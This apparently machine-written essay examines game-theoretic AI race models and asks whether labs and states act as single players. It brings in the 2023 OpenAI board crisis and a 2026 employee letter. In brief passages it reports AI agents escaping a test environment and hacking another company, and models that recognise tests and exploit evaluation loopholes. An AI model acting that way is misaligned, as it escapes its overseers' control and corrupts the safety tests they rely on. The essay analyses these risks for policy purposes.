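# How well formal AI race models describe real AI labs

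## How a standard AI race model works and what it claims

An AI race model is a mathematical game in which developers compete to reach a powerful AI system first and can gain speed by giving up safety. The players represent companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, or states such as the United States and China. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which presents one of the newest of these models, builds on the patent race models that economists began publishing in 1979, in which firms compete to be first with an invention. AI race models add the possibility that the winner's invention ruins everyone.

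Researchers use these games to predict how laboratories and governments will behave, and to argue for policies such as merging projects, sharing profits or agreeing to slow down. In both cases, they assume that real developers resemble the players closely enough for the results to apply.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman set out the standard model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), an eight-page technical report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Later authors extend their game or explain how their own games differ from it.

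### The rules of the game

Each of n teams is randomly assigned a capability c, with every value between 0 and some maximum µ equally likely. Capability stands for talent, money and whatever else determines how fast a team could go if it took no precautions. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI.

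Once a team wins, the outcome depends only on its safety level, s. The AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team that wins and succeeds gets a payoff of 1, and a disaster leaves every team with 0. If a rival wins and succeeds, a losing team gets 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity, the amount it loses when a rival succeeds instead. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives the example of e = 0.4, where a team regards a rival's victory as 40% as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues exclude enmity above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

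Going from full safety to none adds exactly one point to a team's score. The maximum capability, µ, therefore measures how large differences in skill can be relative to the most a team can gain by giving up safety. If µ is 10, a weak team will usually lose to a strong one even if it abandons safety entirely. If µ is 0.1, the worst team can overtake the best by setting its safety level slightly more than 0.1 below the best team's. Armstrong and colleagues think policy can do little about µ because the technology largely determines it, but they suggest steering research towards approaches where taking risks brings little advantage.

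### Equilibrium, and why a race need not be a prisoner's dilemma

To predict the outcome, Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only its own. This outcome can still be bad for every player. Armstrong and colleagues imagine teams reaching it in small steps. Each team reduces its safety a little, the others respond by doing the same, and the reductions stop when the added risk from a further cut would outweigh the better chance of winning.

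The prisoner's dilemma is the best-known game with a bad equilibrium. Each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet when both defect they end up worse off than if neither had. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the geopolitical AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. Each of two economies values its own AI capability minus some multiple of the rival's, so an economy that pauses alone loses ground. In equilibrium, both reduce alignment (the work of making AI systems do what people intend) to the lowest viable level.

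Only some races fit that description. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) illustrates this with a small game in which two players each play either safe or unsafe throughout. Two safe players earn 59 each. An unsafe player who faces a safe one earns 121.6 if it escapes disaster, and the safe one earns 5.4. Two unsafe players earn 68 each if they escape disaster.

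If unsafe play carries a 30% risk of losing everything, it earns an average of 85.1 against a safe rival, compared with 59 for safe play. Against an unsafe rival it earns 47.6, compared with 5.4 for safe play. Both players therefore choose unsafe play and get 47.6 each, though they would get 59 each if both played safe. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the risk is 60%, unsafe play earns only 48.6 against a safe rival, so safe play is the best response to safe play. Unsafe play is still the best response to unsafe play, earning 27.2 compared with 5.4. Mutual safety and mutual unsafe play are then both equilibria, and each player needs assurance that the other will play safe. The prisoner's dilemma gives way to this second game at a risk of about 51.5%, and above about 92% mutual safety is the only equilibrium. Anyone who calls the AI race a prisoner's dilemma is therefore assuming something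 about how dangerous cutting corners is, and to whom. In the baseline model, too, full safety is the equilibrium for some values of n, e and µ.

### Solving the baseline model

Armstrong and colleagues solve their game for three states of knowledge. In the simplest, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. They considered this close to the position of AI researchers in 2013, who knew their own resources fairly well but had little idea how hard the problem was. Since all teams are in the same position, they all choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n.

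Let one team lower its safety level by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. A win is worth s to it on average, and a loss to an equally careful rival is worth (1 − e)s, so turning a loss into a win gains it se. The expected benefit of the cut is therefore ε·se/µ. The cost falls in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which have probability 1/n: its AI is now more likely to fail by ε, for an expected loss of ε/n. At the equilibrium the benefit and the cost cancel:

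se/µ = 1/n, and so s = µ/(en),

with 1 as the upper limit. The risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), and it reaches zero once µ is as large as en. Most of what people take from the model is visible in that fraction. More teams or more enmity lower the safety level, and a larger role for skill raises it.

If each team knows its own capability and nobody else's, its choice depends on what it knows. A team with capability x picks s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to a limit of 1. Strong teams can afford caution and weak teams gamble. The strongest team still wins, so disaster threatens mainly when even the strongest is weak. Averaged over all possible winners, the risk is

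"Racing to the Precipice" models n teams racing to build AI, each with a capability drawn uniformly between 0 and µ. Each team chooses how much safety to trade for speed, and e measures how much it dislikes another team winning. If each team knows only its own capability, the probability of disaster is 1 − nµ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) when µ is below en − e + 1, and (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) otherwise.

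When every team knows every capability, the only feature of those capabilities that affects the outcome is the gap Δ between the top two teams. If the leader chooses safety level s, the runner-up can still win by choosing a level just below s − Δ. Winning this way is worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, while staying behind is worth (1 − e)s, so it gains nothing by overtaking as long as s is at most Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses Δ/e, or full safety if the gap is larger than e, which makes close races the most dangerous. The average risk is 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) if µ is below e. For larger µ, the average risk is that expression plus (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ).

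The table applies these formulas with µ = 1.5.

| Teams and enmity | No capability known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = 2, e = 1 | 25% | 50% | about 52% |
| n = 3, e = 1 | 50% | 62.5% | about 63% |
| n = 2, e = 0.5 | 0% | about 33% | about 30% |

For two teams at full enmity, the first figure is 1 − 1.5/2, the second is 1 − 3/6, and the third is 1 − 1.5/3 plus a correction of just under 0.02. In every column, adding a third team raises the risk and halving enmity lowers it.

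In the bottom row, where enmity is 0.5, telling the teams about each other's capabilities lowers the risk from 33% to 30%. This contradicts the abstract, where Armstrong and colleagues state that danger increases the more teams know about their own and each other's capabilities. The body of their report says instead that complete ignorance is always safest, and that µ and e determine whether it is worse for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's. Extra teams also make the race safer in the exceptional case where each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because it becomes less likely that all of them are weak. At e = 0.5 and µ = 5, the formula gives a risk of 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five.

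In all three states of knowledge, risk rises with enmity and falls as skill matters more. Based on the model's effects, Armstrong and colleagues favour building trust between groups, sharing technology and merging projects. They also suggest that keeping private knowledge secret could help where enmity or capability is high, but concede in a footnote that secrecy makes trust harder to build.

Bova and colleagues apply the enmity result to a Windfall Clause, under which developers promise in advance to donate a share of any extremely large profits from AI to good causes. Losing is then less bad, because the winner keeps less. If the promised share is τ, and a team regards a donation as a fraction d as bad as a disaster, the pledge multiplies enmity by (1 − τ)/(1 − τd). With half the profits pledged and d = 0.4, enmity of 1 falls to an effective 0.625. In the two-team race with all capabilities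 known, that lowers the risk from 52% to about 36%. The clause looks attractive on these figures, but the argument depends on one effect in one model, so it matters whether real developers respond to the size of the prize as the model's teams do.

### Three claims that need different evidence

External validity is the degree to which a result from a model or experiment holds for the real actors people apply it to. How much external validity a race model needs depends on what someone wants to use it to claim.

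The baseline model is enough to support the most modest claim, that a race can lead to catastrophe without malice or stupidity. Every team in the model prefers a safe AI to a disaster and none makes a mistake, yet at full enmity, two teams that know their own capabilities still end up with a 50% chance of disaster. How realistic the details are hardly matters for showing that this is possible.

A directional prediction, which economists call a comparative static, is a claim that risk rises or falls when one condition changes, such as "Mergers between teams make disaster less likely." To guide policy, the change must have the same effect in the real world, which contains many things the model leaves out. Sugden's *Credible Worlds* (2000), an essay on what economic models tell us about reality, explains why this requires a further inference. His main examples include Thomas Schelling's model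 of segregation, in which coins on a checkerboard are moved whenever too few of their neighbours are of their own kind. Sharply divided neighbourhoods appear even when the required share is fairly low. The model establishes this result only for the checkerboard, so concluding that mild preferences do segregate real cities, and not merely that they could, requires induction from the model's world to the real one. Sugden thinks this inference is more trustworthy the more easily we can see the model's world as one that might have existed.

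The hardest claim to support is a numerical estimate of the risk. The 25% and 52% in the table are not estimates, because Armstrong and colleagues measured neither µ nor e. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* attempts a real estimate. It splits the pressure to race into three parts: the discounting of future payoffs, the danger that one developer's speed imposes on others (the hazard externality), and the contest itself. It then computes the size of each part for a calibrated period of AI takeoff. The paper presents this decomposition "and its size" as new, since the mechanisms were already familiar. Every error in the calibration or the equations carries over into the resulting numbers, including errors that would not change a prediction of direction alone.

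Gibbard and Varian (1978), in *Economic Models*, describe a model as a formal system together with a story that interprets it. In the baseline model, AI appears only in the story. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the equations would stay the same if "AI" were replaced with a doomsday weapon or an easy way to bioengineer anything. Armstrong and colleagues had themselves offered the model for other technology races with a large prize for coming first. Because the derivation is this general, it cannot establish whether AI laboratories are a good example of such a race.

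### Replacing one assumption at a time

A model with unrealistic assumptions can still be useful. Gibbard and Varian compare models to caricatures, whose assumptions serve "to exaggerate or isolate some feature of reality", and they ask that the conclusions still hold when the caricature changes. Robustness analysis tests this by replacing one assumption, deriving the result again, and seeing how much of it still holds.

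Some assumptions need testing more than others. *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis* (Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni, 2010) distinguishes three kinds. Substantial assumptions describe the cause that the modeller cares about, such as the trade-off between safety and speed in the baseline model. Galilean assumptions exclude other influences, for example by leaving out a regulator. Tractability assumptions keep the algebra manageable. If a result disappears when a tractability assumption changes, it was probably an artefact, because nobody had a reason to believe that assumption.

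The model assumes that capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and µ to keep the math tractable. Suppose instead that they follow an exponential distribution with average m, which has no upper limit and makes very capable teams rare. When no team knows any capability, cutting safety by ε then raises the chance of winning by ε/(nm) rather than ε/µ. Setting the benefit equal to the cost as before gives s = m/e, which doesn't depend on the number of teams. Under the original assumption, extra teams narrow the typical gap between the top two because no capability can exceed µ. With exponential capabilities, that gap has the same distribution however many teams enter. If the upper tail is longer still, as in a Pareto distribution, the gap widens with each entrant, and when all capabilities are known, more competitors make the leader safer. The model's warning about the number of teams therefore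 depends on the assumption of an even spread, but its warning about enmity does not, because e is in the denominator throughout.

This suggests judging the model's larger simplifications by whether replacing them reverses a directional prediction or only changes the size of an effect. If more teams mean more danger in one version and less in another, a policymaker who wants fewer laboratories has to know which version is closer to reality. If the risk only falls from 52% to 36%, the same advice applies but is less urgent. An effect that vanishes, as with the exponential distribution, falls in between, though for practical purposes it is closer to a reversal. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), the journal version of the report, qualifies its conclusions in much the same way: the model points towards safer development "should these results persist in more realistic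 models and analysis".

Five simplifications separate the baseline model most visibly from the laboratories that it is supposed to describe.

- Each developer is a single decision-maker with one set of preferences. Some models simplify further: *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) has two identical players, a choice that fits a race between the United States and China, and its authors grant that private companies and smaller states may be playing too.
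- Safety is one number, and every unit of it costs the same amount of speed.
- There is a finish line with a prize for the winner, and the highest score wins for certain, however small the lead. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), by contrast, a lead only improves the odds.
- Only the winner's AI can cause the disaster.
- Each team chooses its safety level once. *To regulate or not* (2019) spreads the race over many rounds, and in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) two firms choose their speed at every date, with the result that racing and pacing (holding capabilities to the speed at which safety advances) can both be equilibria under the same conditions.

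Armstrong and colleagues concede part of this in the footnotes to their 2013 report. They mention that one could give different pairs of teams different levels of enmity, make safety levels and outcomes uncertain, or let the race unfold over time instead of jumping to the equilibrium. Another footnote rules out disasters caused by a loser by definition, because a team whose careless AI arrives first counts as the winner. They do not discuss disagreements inside a team, or precautions that don't slow a team down.

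Replacing these assumptions one at a time has a weakness that philosophers of science have debated for decades. The biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that many models may agree because of something they have in common rather than because of anything about the world. Kuorikoski and colleagues reply that robustness analysis was never meant to replace data. They say it shows that a conclusion does not depend on a particular false assumption, which should raise our confidence in the conclusion if we already had some reason to believe the substantial assumptions. *Incredible Worlds, Credible Results* (Kuorikoski and Lehtinen 2009) answers Sugden similarly, arguing that a model is an aid to inference and that varying it tests how reliable the inference is. But this reply requires the variants' errors to be independent, and *The epistemic value of independent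 lies* (Harris 2021) argues that the kind of independence Kuorikoski and colleagues require is unattainable. The paper by Kuorikoski and colleagues itself includes a case that counts against them, in which several evolutionary models agreed that selection between groups has no effect and the philosopher William Wimsatt traced the agreement to a bias that all of them shared.

AI race models have the same problem. The variants change who moves when, how a lead turns into victory and who suffers from a disaster, but they all assume that developers see themselves as competing for an advantage and that going faster means accepting more danger. If those assumptions are wrong, the variants can all agree on a wrong prediction. A prediction that survives two changes made separately might also fail when both are made at once. More derivations can deal with combined changes, but testing the shared assumptions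 requires evidence from outside the models about how people behave when put in such a race and what the labs have done.

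## Labs and states treated as single decision-makers

The baseline model would treat a company such as OpenAI as one team with one capability, one enmity and one safety level. Political scientists call such a decision-maker a unitary actor. The team has one goal, because a single number, e, measures how much it minds losing. It has one set of beliefs, because everyone in the team knows whatever the team knows about capabilities. It fully controls its own conduct, because the AI it builds has the safety level it picks. Real labs can violate any one of these three assumptions without violating the others, and each violation affects the model's predictions differently.

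### The OpenAI board crisis of 2023

Founders, directors, investors, safety researchers and product teams want different things from a lab, and at OpenAI their differences became public in November 2023. A nonprofit board governed the company, and its former director Tasha McCauley later testified that OpenAI had been "structured to resist pressure from investors" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). On Friday 17 November the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" (Fortune, 2023). By Monday night, 747 of the 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors who were holding out resigned (The Irish Times, *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*, 2023). On Tuesday OpenAI agreed to take Altman back.

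A single player with stable preferences would have had no reason to reverse itself in four days, because its rivals, its technology and the prize had not changed. The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman as chief executive, but the employees could leave together, and Microsoft had jobs for them. Investors also pressed for the dismissal to be reversed. Some venture capital firms' stakes could have fallen to zero without Altman, and a Fortune reporter understood, but had not confirmed, that one of those firms had helped draft the employees' petition.

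The main inquiry into the episode attributed the chief executive's dismissal to a loss of trust and ruled out concerns about product safety or the pace of development, according to the summary that OpenAI published. This counts against reading the episode as a dispute over speed between a cautious board and a chief executive in a hurry. The law firm WilmerHale conducted the inquiry, interviewing dozens of people and reviewing more than 30,000 documents. A committee of the reconstituted board commissioned it, so it is not a disinterested source, but the former director Helen Toner also testified to "a pattern of behavior" with no single cause, according to Newsday. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* is in tension with the review, as it lists an early deployment of the GPT-4 model in India among the board's red flags.

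The crisis at OpenAI shows that employees and investors can overrule the people formally in charge of a lab, but it is poor evidence that either side wanted the company to go slower. Any effect on safety came later and less directly. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's preparations for highly capable AI, testified that the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience, and that OpenAI later disbanded both her team and another that worked on keeping AI under human control.

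### The employee letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement about the speed of AI research. It had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and more than 1,200 within days. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, and described each company and country as under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

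Some of the labs' leaders also signed, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had made supportive statements as companies, while Meta declined to comment and Google had not responded. On this question, OpenAI and Anthropic looked much more like single decision-makers than OpenAI had in 2023.

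The letter is good evidence that people at every level of these labs accept the race model's diagnosis. It doesn't establish that the diagnosis is right, since competitive pressure is also a convenient explanation for anyone who would rather not slow down. The signatories also disagreed about what should follow. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that they asked for the ability to slow down, not for a pause, and quotes some signatories' doubts. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but he preferred having a plan to panicking.

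The letter also contained no threat. In 2023, 97% of one company's workforce said they would leave, and within days they had changed who ran it. In 2026, many more people, spread over several companies, asked a government to act. akrolsmir (2026), a user of the code-sharing site GitHub who copied the list on the first day, counted 267 anonymous signatories, nearly a quarter of the total. The letter does not show how much any of them could slow their own employer.

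### What leaders know and what they control

In the baseline model, teams may not know one another's capabilities, but members of the same team never have different information. Testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI describes a lab where information was not shared so freely. McCauley said the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Shivon Zilis, another former director, said the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT without any communication with the board (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Mira Murati, the former technology chief, testified that Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board (Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury*, 2026).

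None of these accounts is a court finding. Altman said he "was not trying to deceive the board", ABC7 News reported in *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The judge accepted the jury's verdict for OpenAI and dismissed Musk's claims, KTVU reported in *Live updates*. But the model's assumption fails even if everyone was honest, because directors who learn of a release afterwards cannot have chosen its safety level. Leaders may also not know what their systems are doing. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked another company.

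Leaders can lack control even when they are well informed. Campbell testified that Microsoft, a partner outside OpenAI's chain of command, deployed GPT-4 in India through Bing before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated the model, according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026).

The baseline model can show roughly how much imperfect control within labs raises the risk of disaster. In a race between two labs with full enmity and µ = 1.5, where neither knows either lab's capability, each leader chooses a safety level of 0.75, which gives a 25% risk. If product teams at both labs quietly skip another 0.1 of precautions, the risk rises to 35%, and neither lab gains on the other because both speed up equally. Leaders who expected the shortfall would set their rules at 0.85 and get the 0.75 they wanted. The model's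 prediction is therefore least accurate when leaders don't know that their control is imperfect.

### Can "the US" and "China" each be one player?

The political scientist Graham Allison made the best-known case against treating a government as one mind in *Essence of Decision* (1971), his study of the Cuban missile crisis. He explained the crisis first as a contest between two rational states, and then in two other ways. One focuses on organisational routines. Moscow wanted secrecy, but Soviet crews in Cuba built missile sites in their standard pattern and left them uncamouflaged, which helped American analysts recognise them. The other, bureaucratic politics, treats a policy as the result of bargaining among officials whose posts give them different stakes, so it may be nobody's first choice. An AI pause could fail in either way. An agency might have no routine for inspecting data centres,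 or a defence ministry and a trade ministry might settle on a rule that they both accept but that doesn't restrain anyone.

Robert Putnam, in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), described international negotiation as a two-level game, in which a leader bargains with foreign governments and must also win approval at home. He called the set of agreements that would win this approval the win-set. Two countries can reach a deal only if their win-sets overlap. A small win-set makes a deal less likely, but it can strengthen a negotiator, who can truthfully say that nothing more generous would be approved. Putnam also distinguished voluntary defection, where a leader chooses to break a deal, from involuntary defection, where the leader wants to keep it but cannot. A race model that treats each state as a single decision-maker includes only voluntary defection.

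In these terms, the employee letter may matter more to states than to labs. According to Axios, roughly 40% of the US stock market is tied to AI, which gives many voters and donors a reason to oppose a slowdown and so narrows the American win-set. Lab leaders who publicly ask for pacing tools widen it at least a little, because they are among the people best placed to block a deal.

Writers on the race often slide from companies to countries. When the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, argued that a moratorium on superintelligence would hand China an advantage, its illustration was a roadmap announced by the head of Alibaba, a private company, as *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* recounts. (That paper's own model of two states leaves out the ruling party's interest in keeping power, as its authors acknowledge.)

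The predicted risk depends heavily on who counts as a player. Suppose three labs compete in each of two countries, again with µ = 1.5, full enmity and no capability known. If each country acts as one player, n is 2 and the risk is 25%. If all six labs choose for themselves, each picks a safety level of 0.25 and the risk is 75%. Labs may mind a compatriot's victory less. If their enmity is 0.4 towards their two domestic rivals and 1 towards the three foreign ones, the average enmity is 0.76 and the risk is still 67%.

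A race model can therefore treat "the US" as one player only on matters where Washington can bind its labs. According to Axios, the Trump administration became the industry's gatekeeper after Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 what its Mythos model could do to software security, so the administration may have a say over which models reach the public. But the letter's signatories asked for tools to control the pace of research inside the labs because they think nobody has them yet. Beijing may have more control over its companies, but it would still need agencies and firms to carry out its decisions. Once an open-weight model is released, anyone can download and run it, and no government can recall it.

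### Populations that imitate success

Defenders of the unitary actor assumption can reply that it doesn't require people inside a lab to agree. Labs that play the race badly will fall behind, and others will copy those that play it well, so the survivors should look like optimisers whatever happens inside them. Evolutionary game theory models this process. Its players each follow a fixed strategy, collect payoffs, and sometimes switch to the strategy of someone who has done better, rather than calculating a best response.

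In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) gave each member of a population one of two strategies, always safe or always unsafe. Each member races against its neighbours in a network and adds up its payoffs. Then a randomly chosen member, A, compares its total payoff, f(A), with f(B), the total of a randomly chosen neighbour, B, and copies B's strategy with probability 1/(1 + exp(f(A) − f(B))). If B's total is 5 higher, A copies B's strategy more than 99% of the time.

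In one setting of the model, a race takes 100 rounds, and unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast but brings a 50% chance of a disaster that wipes out the unsafe player's gains. Two safe players earn about 51 each per round. An unsafe player earns about 76 against a safe one, which earns about 2, and two unsafe players earn about 38 each. Everyone would be better off if all played safe, but unsafe play spreads when every player interacts with every other. Placing the players on a grid, with four neighbours each, barely changes this.

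The outcome improves markedly in scale-free networks, where most members have few links and a few hubs have very many. This is probably because safe hubs earn more than unsafe ones once their neighbours have copied them, so others are more likely to imitate them. An unsafe hub with 20 links does well until its neighbours copy it, but then earns about 20 × 38 = 760 a round, compared with about 20 × 51 = 1,020 for a safe hub whose neighbours have copied it. Cimpeanu and colleagues conclude that diversity reduces the need for regulation, and that regulators could concentrate on a few well-connected developers. In very long races, one permanently safe player at the largest hub usually converted the whole population, even when the risk was so low that faster development would have been better for everyone.

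How far this applies to AI labs depends on how payoffs are calculated. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each member's payoff by its number of links, as if every link had an upkeep cost, the advantage of scale-free networks disappeared. The payoffs are also averages that include the effect of disasters. A lab watching unsafe rivals that have been lucky so far would see them earning about 76 against each other, not 38, and by that measure an unsafe hub does better than a safe one. Labs that imitate each other can therefore learn caution from frequent failures, but this is much less useful against a catastrophe that happens once.

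The model's populations had up to 1,024 members, far more than there are frontier labs. Members differ in how many links they have, but not in their goals. Each is still a single decision-maker, although it imitates others instead of optimising, and the model does not represent what happens inside a lab.

### A chief who wants speed and a staff who do not

A small extension of the baseline model puts a conflict inside the lab. Return to two labs with µ = 1.5, full enmity and no capability known. Each has a chief who cares only about the race, and who would pick a safety level of 0.75. The staff prefer caution, and by resigning, leaking or working slowly they can impose a cost of k(1 − s) on a chief who chooses level s. Cutting safety by a tiny amount ε now costs the chief ε/n + kε, while the benefit is still ε·se/µ. Setting the two equal gives

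s = µ(1/n + k)/e,

again with 1 as the upper limit. With k = 0.1, both chiefs choose 0.9, and the risk falls from 25% to 10%.

This is the strongest defence of treating a lab as a single actor. The chief foresees the cost and takes it into account, so an analyst can still model the lab as one player by subtracting k(1 − s) from its payoff. An analyst who omitted this term because they didn't know about the staff could explain the level of 0.9 by assuming an enmity of 0.83 instead of 1, but would then predict a 40% risk after a third lab joined, when the correct figure is 35%.

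Staff pressure also lowers the risk when only one lab has it. That lab chooses about 0.88 and wins about 47% of the time. Its rival becomes more careful too, choosing about 0.83, because it now wins more often without cutting corners and so has more to lose from an accident. The total risk is about 15%. In this version of the game, a lab that slows down alone wins slightly less often but makes everyone safer, which is a more hopeful result than the letter's signatories seem to expect.

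The defence fails if k isn't a fixed feature of the lab. Protest is safer for 700 employees than for one, so each may join only if the others will. The same lab, with the same people and rivals, can then settle at 0.9 if employees expect others to join or at 0.75 if they don't, and no payoff function for "the lab" predicts which. Management can influence those expectations. In 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns outside their companies, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. More recently, CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* reported that OpenAI defended firing safety researchers who said the dismissals would make others afraid to speak up.

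Employees whose wealth depends on the company's growth may instead punish a chief for being slow, which makes k negative. At k = −0.1, the safety level drops to 0.6 and the risk rises to 40%. The 2023 revolt showed that OpenAI's employees had leverage, but not whether k was positive or negative.

A board may not even have consistent preferences. Suppose one of three directors ranks releasing a model now first, testing it further second, and shelving it third. Another ranks testing first, shelving second, and release third, and the last ranks shelving first, release second, and testing third. They would choose release over testing, testing over shelving, and shelving over release, each by two votes to one. The lab's choice would therefore depend on who sets the order of the votes.

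### Which directional predictions change

In the baseline model, adding a team makes the race more dangerous, but staff leverage can reverse this effect. An employee's threat to leave carries more weight when there are other labs to join. During the 2023 crisis at OpenAI, Murati feared losing researchers to Google's DeepMind and to xAI, according to Antena 3's *Dezvăluiri din interiorul OpenAI în procesul lui Elon Musk cu Sam Altman*. In the example above, a third lab makes the race safer if its arrival raises staff leverage, k, by more than 1/6, the difference between 1/2 and 1/3. If k is 0 with two labs and 0.2 with three, the third lab lowers the risk from 25% to 20%. A merger would undo that reduction, so the baseline argument for merging projects needs evidence about where dissatisfied staff would go. Nobody has measured k, and it might well be too small for a third lab to lower the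 risk.

Enmity still has an effect, because e stays in the denominator however the staff behave. It is less clear whose enmity counts. The Windfall Clause lowers enmity by making victory less profitable, which should matter to investors. But Musk testified that he had co-founded OpenAI as a counterweight to Google because he worried about Google's approach to AI safety, and a pledge to give away profits would not change such a motive.

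The extension also predicts that risk depends on how much staff know about a lab's safety cuts. The baseline model cannot represent this because it treats each team as a single decision-maker. If staff notice only half of the cuts, the chief faces half the cost, and the risk in the two-lab example is 17.5% instead of 10%. Protecting whistleblowers would then make the race safer without changing the number of labs, the prize or what any lab knows about its rivals. If k is negative, the effect reverses, because staff punish slowness and would punish the chief more if they saw more of the lab's precautions.

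## Safety treated as one number traded against speed

The baseline model gives each lab a score of c − s, its capability minus its safety level. This formula rests on three assumptions. First, precautions form a single quantity, so a lab can change how many it takes but not the mix. Second, each added unit of safety slows the lab by the same amount. Third, the lab picks s directly, so it knows how much safety it has.

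The baseline model assumes that each unit of safety slows a lab by the same amount, which is probably wrong but does little harm. In the calibrated takeoff of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a lab that cuts the share of its computing power devoted to capability research from 50% to 25% finishes after 22.1 months instead of 18, a delay of about 0.16 months per percentage point. By the same formula, a further cut to 12.5% delays the finish to about 26.6 months, or 0.36 months per point. If each added unit of safety also slows a lab more than the one before, the equilibrium condition in the baseline model becomes s × (speed lost to the last unit of safety) = µ/(en). More teams or more enmity still lower s, so the directional predictions still hold.

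The assumption that a lab knows its own s is a bigger problem. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that testing before release has become less reliable, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Random errors in a lab's estimate of s would matter little in the baseline race model, since they cancel out on average, but an AI model that behaves better when it recognises a test leads its developer to overestimate s. This has the same effect as product teams quietly skipping precautions. If tests overstate s by 0.1, the risk in the earlier two-lab race rises from 25% to 35%.

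### What the number merges

A lab's precautions include at least five kinds of work, and they affect its speed and its sales differently.

- Reliability means correct answers, and agents that don't delete a customer's files. It takes engineering time, but customers pay for it, so a lab that neglects it loses sales.
- Safeguards against misuse, such as filters that block questions about weapons, use computing power and irritate legitimate users, while most of the people they protect are not customers. They can also get a product out sooner. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Without the safeguards, the companies would have had to hold the models back or accept the risk.
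- Security and containment slow researchers down, because they have to work behind access controls and isolate the agents they test. Security also stops rivals from stealing a model, so it protects a lead, and business customers ask for it. Few customers ask how well a lab contains its own experimental agents.
- Alignment research takes people and computing power away from capability research. Some of it pays for itself: training models on human ratings of their answers made chatbots less toxic and also easier to sell. Research on how a much more capable system might deceive its developers has little to offer a customer today.
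- Testing delays a release for as long as the tests last, and it rarely brings in sales unless a buyer or regulator demands the results. It doesn't make a model safer by itself. It tells the lab roughly what s is, and s rises only if someone acts on the findings.

Reliability fits the term c − s worst. Testing time fits it best, which is one reason reports of shortened testing get so much attention.

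### Competition can raise one kind of safety and lower another

A small example shows what can go wrong when one number stands for all of this. Two labs share a market worth 1. Each chooses a level r of reliability and a level x of protection for outsiders, such as safeguards against misuse. Reliability attracts customers. Protecting outsiders loses some, because it delays the product. If the rival's levels are r′ and x′, a lab's market share is

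1/2 + t(r − r′) − t(x − x′),

where t measures how readily customers switch. Reliability costs r²/2 and protection costs x²/2. The lab also gains 0.8x from protecting outsiders, because it faces fewer lawsuits or because its leaders care.

At reliability r, a small increase brings in t per unit and costs r per unit, so each lab chooses r = t. At protection x, a small increase brings in 0.8 − t per unit and costs x per unit, so each lab chooses x = 0.8 − t. When customers are fairly loyal (t = 0.2), reliability is 0.2 and protection is 0.6. When they switch easily (t = 0.5), reliability is 0.5 and protection is 0.3. The total is 0.8 in both cases, so an analyst who saw only the total would conclude that competition had no effect on safety, although both labs had halved their protection of outsiders. If reliability cost half as much, the same change in t would raise the total from 1.0 to 1.3,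 while protection would still fall by half.

One could repair the baseline model by letting s stand for x alone and counting reliability as part of capability. This is a fair reading of Armstrong and colleagues, since their s is the chance of avoiding a disaster that ruins everyone. But it limits the evidence that can test the model. Falling error rates or a bigger safety team would count toward s only to the extent that they make a disaster less likely, and the same team may work on both reliability and disaster prevention.

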